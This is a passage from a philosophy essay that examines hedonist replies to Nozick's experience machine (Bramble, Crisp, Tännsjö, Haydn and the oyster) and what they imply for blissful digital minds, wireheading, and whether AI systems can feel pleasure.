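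Bramble needs the pleasures missing from the machine to be very intense because, as he notes, they would have to be worth more than everything the machine could offer in their place. His argument shows how this could be true but gives little reason to think it is. If people overlook pleasures that build up slowly and absorb their attention, they may also overlook the pleasures of learning and art, which the machine could supply in abundance.

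Bramble's main illustration is the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero, Truman Burbank, has unknowingly starred in a television programme since birth. Skilled actors play his friends and family. Bramble describes Truman as miserable because none of them loves him, and says that he is drawn at once to Lauren, the one person on the set who feels real affection for him. An article from the Templeton Foundation describes the same character as enjoying "an idyllic existence" until he notices clues that something is wrong. The film can't settle the question, because its makers decided how Truman would feel.

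The idea of a shared machine gives Bramble better support. He thinks many people would gladly enter a virtual world with their friends and families, and that many would enter Nozick's machine alone if they had no loved ones or faced a life of solitary confinement. This fits Weijers's finding that people were more willing to plug in when their friends and families had already done so. Bramble argues that if contact with reality were good in itself, it would be odd for contact with other people to matter so much more than contact with the rest of reality. But a critic of hedonism can reply that real relationships are good in themselves, which explains the appeal of the shared machine at least as well without assuming any hidden pleasures.

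### If the machine could provide them

In Nozick's description, a user can have the experience of "loving someone and being loved in return", with all the pleasure this brings. So Nozick seems to stipulate what Bramble doubts. Bramble replies that it is easy to stipulate that a machine could work out how a loving friend would behave, but very hard to imagine how it would do so. He concedes that if it could, plugging in would be best. He accepts that this may not seem right, but argues that our intuitions about such a machine are "virtually worthless" until we have a clear idea of how it works.

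Bramble describes the Same-Experiences Machine. Assuming the universe is deterministic, it calculates everything that would have happened if you had stayed in reality, then gives you exactly the experiences you would have had. You get the pleasures of love because the machine copies them from the life you would have led with people who love you. Bramble thinks plugging in would be no worse for you than staying out, though he accepts that not everyone will agree.

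This example creates a problem for Bramble. Suppose that the machine copies your future exactly but leaves out one toothache. Hedonism now implies that plugging in would be better for you than staying with the people you love, because you would have all the same pleasures, including those of love, without the toothache. Bramble would presumably accept this. But many people will find it hard to believe that they would be better off leaving everyone behind to avoid a toothache, and he can't dismiss their judgement by saying that they don't understand how the machine works, because it works in the same way as his own.

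He responds similarly to the case of the deceived businessman, a happy man who, like the one in Nozick's 1989 example, doesn't know that his family and colleagues despise him. Bramble says that no family could fake love so well for years. The man would miss some of the pleasures of love and probably feel some alienation, even if he never suspected the truth. Bramble then imagines a man who can't feel the pleasures of love at all, and suggests that his family's lack of love would not make him worse off. (He makes this man severely autistic, an assumption about autism that the argument doesn't need.)

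Bramble is probably right that such deception would usually affect how a person feels. That helps explain why we pity the businessman, but the case stipulates that the deception makes no difference to his experience. To discount our judgement about this case, Bramble has to say that we are applying what we know about ordinary families to it. This is close to Silverstein's argument that intuitions formed in ordinary life mislead us about strange cases. Bramble therefore faces his own question about which intuitions we can trust, since a machine that calculates the future of the universe is at least as strange as a family of perfect liars.

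Bramble's doubts about artificial companions are easier to test, at least in principle. He suggests that the pleasures of love may require a subtlety of language, expression and gesture that is beyond AIs, or at least those that are not "real conscious selves". When a reviewer offered the film *Ex Machina* as a counterexample, he replied that its AI seems to give the hero the pleasures of lust and awe, but might not give him all the pleasures of love in the long run, even if it gave him some.

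Asking people how they feel about their AI companions would not settle this. If they said they felt completely loved, Bramble could answer that they don't notice what they are missing. If they said they felt lonely, the cause might be the limits of a particular product, or they might have been lonely before they started using it. A better study would randomly assign people to human or AI companionship and track their moods for years, without relying on their opinion of the relationship. Even a clear result in favour of human companions would apply only to the AIs in the study, not to a machine with conscious inhabitants who really loved the user. Nothing in Bramble's argument suggests that such a machine would leave out any of the pleasures of love.

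## What the replies imply for digital bliss

Digital bliss is great and lasting pleasure in a mind that runs on a computer, assuming such a mind can feel. The term covers three different kinds of life. A mind might live alone in a simulation and take it for reality, as the user of Nozick's machine does. Many minds might share one virtual world and interact there. Or a mind might experience no world at all, only a single intense, unchanging pleasure. This last kind is called wireheading, after the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres.

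The hedonists who answer Nozick write about human users, but their premises also apply to a mind that has only ever lived in a computer. Such a mind closely resembles Crisp's Q, who spends her whole life in the machine, and hedonism implies that it is as well off as a human with the same experiences. Status quo bias can't explain a reader's doubts about this, because the mind gives up no earlier life. If its simulated companions feel nothing, Bramble's argument from love suggests that it may miss some pleasures. Nozick's argument concerns a solitary, deceived user, who has to forget the decision to plug in. A mind that began in a computer need not be deceived, since it could know where it lives and still enjoy its life.

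### Worlds that many minds share

In his essay on virtual reality, Crisp describes Nozick's machine as a playback of experiences that other people had, so its user has no true relationships or achievements. He then imagines a machine that creates a single virtual world much like ours, where all the people connected to it make choices and live together. He thinks friendship and understanding in such a world might be worth as much as they are in the real one, even if what people understand is only the virtual world itself.

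Someone might object that climbing the real Kilimanjaro is more impressive than appearing to climb a mountain that doesn't exist. Crisp answers that a climber in the virtual world really does climb the virtual mountain. She doesn't make it up, and it demands the same planning and skill and carries the same risks. His answer is persuasive about skill but less so about risk, because designers who wanted a blissful world would probably not let climbers fall to their deaths.

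Crisp concludes that the machine has been "a distraction". A theory on which friendship and achievement are good, as well as pleasure, would also imply that life in the shared world is good, so the objection is a problem for every theory on which the real world has no value as such. Hedonists and their critics really disagree about whether anything besides pleasure is good, and critics could raise that question without a machine. Crisp also doubts that the difference between real and virtual matters to well-being. He mentions younger art buyers who treat a digital token of a painting as its virtual equivalent, but their behavior shows at most what people want, not what is good for them.

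One reader replied that Nozick's point was about truth. Hedonism implies that a person could live well even if almost all her beliefs and experiences were false, and the reader rejected this. The reader would accept life in a virtual world as long as its inhabitants could find out that it was virtual and living there didn't damage their ability to tell truth from error. Crisp answered that we can test the value of knowledge by imagining two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal. Whether someone in a machine can have knowledge is then a separate question.

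Crisp is right that this comparison needs no machine, but the comparison doesn't make hedonism easier to believe, since many people will still prefer the life with knowledge. The reader's conditions also help us think about digital minds, because they distinguish an honest virtual world from a fraudulent one. Another commenter asked what knowledge could be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine. Knowledge could be good in itself without outweighing much pain. If it counts for only a little, a very pleasant deception could still be better for a mind than an honest but duller life.

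Critics who give up hedonism for a desire theory, on which a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, may face the same problem. They usually say that the machine is bad for us because most of us want real friends and achievements. Bramble points out that some people don't want these things, and that we tend to think they are making a mistake rather than conclude that plugging in would be best for them. He suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories, as Nozick intended. Bramble doesn't discuss digital minds in this connection, but they would strengthen the objection, because a designer could give a mind only those desires that its simulation satisfies. A simple desire theory would then imply that the mind's life is excellent.

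### Tännsjö's felt levels

Nozick's machine offers much besides pleasure. Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that this makes it a poor test of hedonism, because a user might plug in to pursue beauty or philosophy inside it. Her own machine removes those other reasons to plug in by offering only pleasure, and few of her respondents welcomed it.

Torbjörn Tännsjö's narrow hedonism gives no reason to turn down digital bliss. In *Narrow Hedonism* (2007), he holds that each sentient being is at one hedonic level at each moment, which is how its whole experience feels. He illustrates this with a graph of one of his days. The line starts below zero when the alarm clock rings, rises with the morning coffee, drops when he reads about a famine and again when he sees a car hit a child, and ends high as he falls asleep. His total well-being for the day is the area between the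 line and the zero axis, with the parts below zero counting as negative.

Critics of hedonism often object that solving a puzzle and quenching a thirst have no feeling in common. Tännsjö replies that they don't need to share one, because each only helps to cause a person's overall hedonic level, which is how good they feel. He compares this level to a mood, and it isn't about anything. His premises therefore imply that a mind in constant bliss would lack nothing that matters to its well-being, even if it had no thoughts and no world to experience.

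Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, adds that felt time counts rather than clock time. Following the economist Edgeworth, he divides experience into the shortest moments its subject can notice and counts the steps of well-being in each. He also counts steps too small to notice directly. Suppose someone can't tell state A from B, or B from C, but can tell that C is worse than A. Then B must lie somewhere between them, although she didn't notice either step.

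Tännsjö accepts what his theory implies about Nozick's machine. He doubts that most people would refuse it, and suspects that some refuse only because they fear its operators or fear being unable to leave. A chance to leave once a year would remove the fear of being trapped. Many people drink alcohol although they know the habit is hard to give up, so he asks why they would turn down a perfect machine with no side effects. This comparison shows only that the machine would be tempting, not that it would be good for them. If Nozick is instead relying on a judgement that plugging in would be unwise, Tännsjö doesn't share it. In a footnote he says he would plug in if those close to him could too and they could keep "artificial contact with each other".

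That proviso moves him from Nozick's solitary machine towards Crisp's shared world. Narrow hedonism doesn't require the proviso for his own sake, because convincing imitations of his family would keep him just as happy. As a utilitarian he also cares about his family's well-being, but that requires only that they be happy, not that they be in contact with him.

Tännsjö's answer to the comparison version is weaker. Bengt Brülde suggested that many people would slightly prefer a life outside the machine even if both lives felt equally good. Tännsjö doubts this and calls it irrelevant even if true. When he tells people without philosophical training that they might be brains in vats and could never find out, they usually ask who cares. But people can shrug off a possibility they can't check and still think it would be bad if it were real.

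### Haydn and the oyster

Adding up felt levels implies that a long enough life of mild pleasure is better than a successful human life, which many people find absurd. In a story from Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), a soul in heaven may become either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will enjoy success, fame and travel, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live for as long as the soul likes.

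The story gives no figures, so suppose that Haydn averages 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.1. Over his 77 years, Haydn accumulates 7,700 units (77 × 100). The oyster passes that total after 77,000 years (7,700 ÷ 0.1). De Lazari-Radek agrees that, according to hedonism, the oyster must eventually overtake Haydn.

Digital minds would not need such long lives. If an oyster-like program had 1,000 times as many noticeable moments per year as Haydn, then on Tännsjö's view of time it would catch up with him in 77 years by the clock. Running the program faster would achieve this only if it produced more felt moments, not just more computation. A wireheaded mind at 1,000 units a year would pass Haydn in less than eight years, even at normal speed.

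De Lazari-Radek thinks we recoil from an animal's life partly because we imagine our human selves living it. She quotes Michael Hauskeller, who remarks that someone can refuse to be a happy oyster without wanting a life of nothing but great literature and classical music. This explains some of the reluctance, but it doesn't make it much easier to accept that the oyster's life is better, because the soul in the story would have an oyster's tastes and would not miss Haydn's.

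John Stuart Mill would have said that Haydn's pleasures are of a higher kind. De Lazari-Radek answers with a dilemma from Henry Sidgwick. Either the higher pleasures are more pleasant, in which case the difference is one of quantity, or something other than pleasantness makes them better, and the view is no longer hedonism. Tännsjö adds that real experiences are hard to sort into higher and lower. His enjoyment of a performance of *Figaro* comes partly from the music, partly from his attraction to one of the singers, and partly from the dinner and wine beforehand, and he sees no sensible way to call it high or low.

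### Pleasures that only repeat

Bramble rejects this way of adding up pleasures, and so avoids the conclusion that the oyster has the better life. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, he argues that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings no new kind of pleasantness into a life, adds nothing in itself to how well that life goes. The oyster would soon run out of new pleasures, so living longer would not make its life better. His premises also imply that a digital mind in unvarying bliss would benefit from feeling its pleasure once but not from another million years of it.

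Bramble considers the objection that repeated pleasures, such as a usual morning coffee or the hundredth smell of a favourite flower, are still good for someone. He replies that many apparent repeats contain something new, such as different company, and that true repeats are still useful because they relax and revive people and help them reach new pleasures. Neither reply applies to a wireheaded mind, since its pleasure never changes and leads to nothing else.

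A more familiar explanation of why variety matters is that people get bored. Bramble accepts this but thinks variety has a further value. The two explanations are hard to separate in human lives, but a designer could build a mind that never got bored, so that its millionth hour felt exactly as good as its first. If boredom is the whole explanation, this mind loses nothing by having no variety, whereas on Bramble's view almost all of its hours are worthless to it, however good they feel. But because Bramble counts a higher degree of an old pleasure as an improvement, the designer could fairly easily keep adding something to the mind's life by slowly increasing the pleasure's intensity.

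It is doubtful that Bramble's view is still hedonism. He defines hedonism as the claim that two beings who feel the same pleasures and pains during their lives must be equally well off in every respect, and his view meets that definition. He argues that hedonists may explain a pleasure's value by more than how pleasant it is, as long as they respect the experience requirement. But on Crisp's definition only pleasantness makes a pleasure good, so a repeat that is just as pleasant as the original should be just as good. Bramble also has to treat the whole life as the basic unit of well-being, whereas Bradley (2021) says that for hedonists the basic units are episodes of pleasure and pain. If Bradley is right, it is hard to see why an earlier episode should cancel the value of a later one.

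Repeated pain is a harder test for Bramble's formula, which treats pains in the same way as pleasures. It implies that an unvarying agony would stop making a life worse once the person had felt it. Bramble's *Passé Pains* defends part of this, suggesting that certain pains that don't bother some people have become "just more of the same" and are no longer bad for them. But suppose a program tortures a digital mind for an hour, erases its memory of that hour, and repeats this for a thousand years. The mind would be as distressed at the end as at the start, yet Bramble's formula implies that the thousand years were no worse for it than the first hour.

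*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (Timmerman and Pereira, 2019) turns this problem into a dilemma. If repeated pains don't count, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than a life of eternal suffering. If they do count, the view treats pains and pleasures differently, which is hard to justify and has strange implications for how to live. For example, someone who had the same delicious breakfast and the same slight headache every day would be worse off with each extra day.

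Discounting repeats without ignoring them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each repeated year counts half as much as the year before. The oyster's total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so Haydn's total stays higher however long the oyster lives. But by the same rule, an eternity of the same agony would be at most twice as bad as its first year.

Computers could also repeat whole lives. Discussing cases like Crisp's P and Q, Bramble is tempted to say that two lives with exactly the same experiences from birth to death belong to a single individual, because there would be only one stream of experience. Applied to software, this would mean that running a thousand exact copies of a blissful mind produces one happy subject. Tännsjö adds up well-being over all sentient beings, so he would have to count a thousand if the copies are separate beings. Bramble's discount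 for repetition would not reduce that number, since it applies only within a life. His single-individual idea looks less attractive when the copies suffer, because it implies that switching off 999 of a thousand identical torture programs would spare nobody any suffering.

### Whether anything feels the bliss

Hedonism doesn't settle whether a digital mind can feel. In machine learning, a reward signal is a number that a training algorithm uses to make some behaviours more likely than others. A programmer can fix that number at its maximum, but this alone gives no reason to think that anything feels good.

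*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, could have well-being even if hedonism is true. It accepts that hedonism would rule this out if pleasure is a distinctive feeling. The case for their well-being may be stronger if an experience is pleasant because its subject likes or wants it. But Crisp, Tännsjö and Bramble all hold that an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, and Bramble argues that hedonists must say this to keep the experience requirement. On their view, a system that acts as if it likes something but has no feelings does not benefit from it.

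Consciousness would not be enough either. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, discusses what David Chalmers calls Vulcans, conscious beings that never feel pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and that all conscious beings have moral status. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, although a rainforest has no welfare. He argues that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have a welfare, and hedonists have to agree. Others think welfare does not require experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists arguments for that view, including one that extends Tom Regan's idea that animals are "subjects of a life" to software.

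Asking a digital mind how it feels would not establish whether it feels bliss. Tännsjö and Bramble both think people can misjudge their own feelings, and a developer could train a system to report bliss whatever it felt, if it felt anything.

### Whether to create blissful minds

If blissful digital minds are possible, hedonism implies that their lives are good for them. Whether anyone ought to create them depends on a further moral premise, such as Tännsjö's view that we ought to produce the greatest total well-being in the universe. He accepts what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller and happier one. He also sees no good reason to rank human happiness above the contentment of other sentient beings. Together these premises imply that filling computers with happy minds would be very good,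 and could be right even if it left human beings somewhat worse off.

Tännsjö draws a similar conclusion about ordinary people. He imagines replacing someone with a person who is slightly happier, does everything slightly better, and makes the people they love slightly happier too. He thinks there is "a positive obligation" to make the exchange if it is painless and has no bad side effects. His reasoning would apply equally to a digital replacement that could feel.

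Hedonists with other moral views need not go so far. They could hold that we ought to benefit people who exist but have no duty to create new happy ones. According to Heathwood, Crisp gives priority to the worse off but also considers the size of the benefits and how many people receive them. On that view, relieving someone's suffering can matter more than giving a somewhat larger benefit to a mind that is already blissful.

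Tännsjö sets no such limit. He accepts that it could be right to torture one person if this gave each of an enormous number of very happy people a brief improvement too small to notice. He thinks we resist this conclusion mainly because we can't imagine very large numbers. If computers could hold enough blissful minds, a utilitarian might actually have to decide whether to make that trade.
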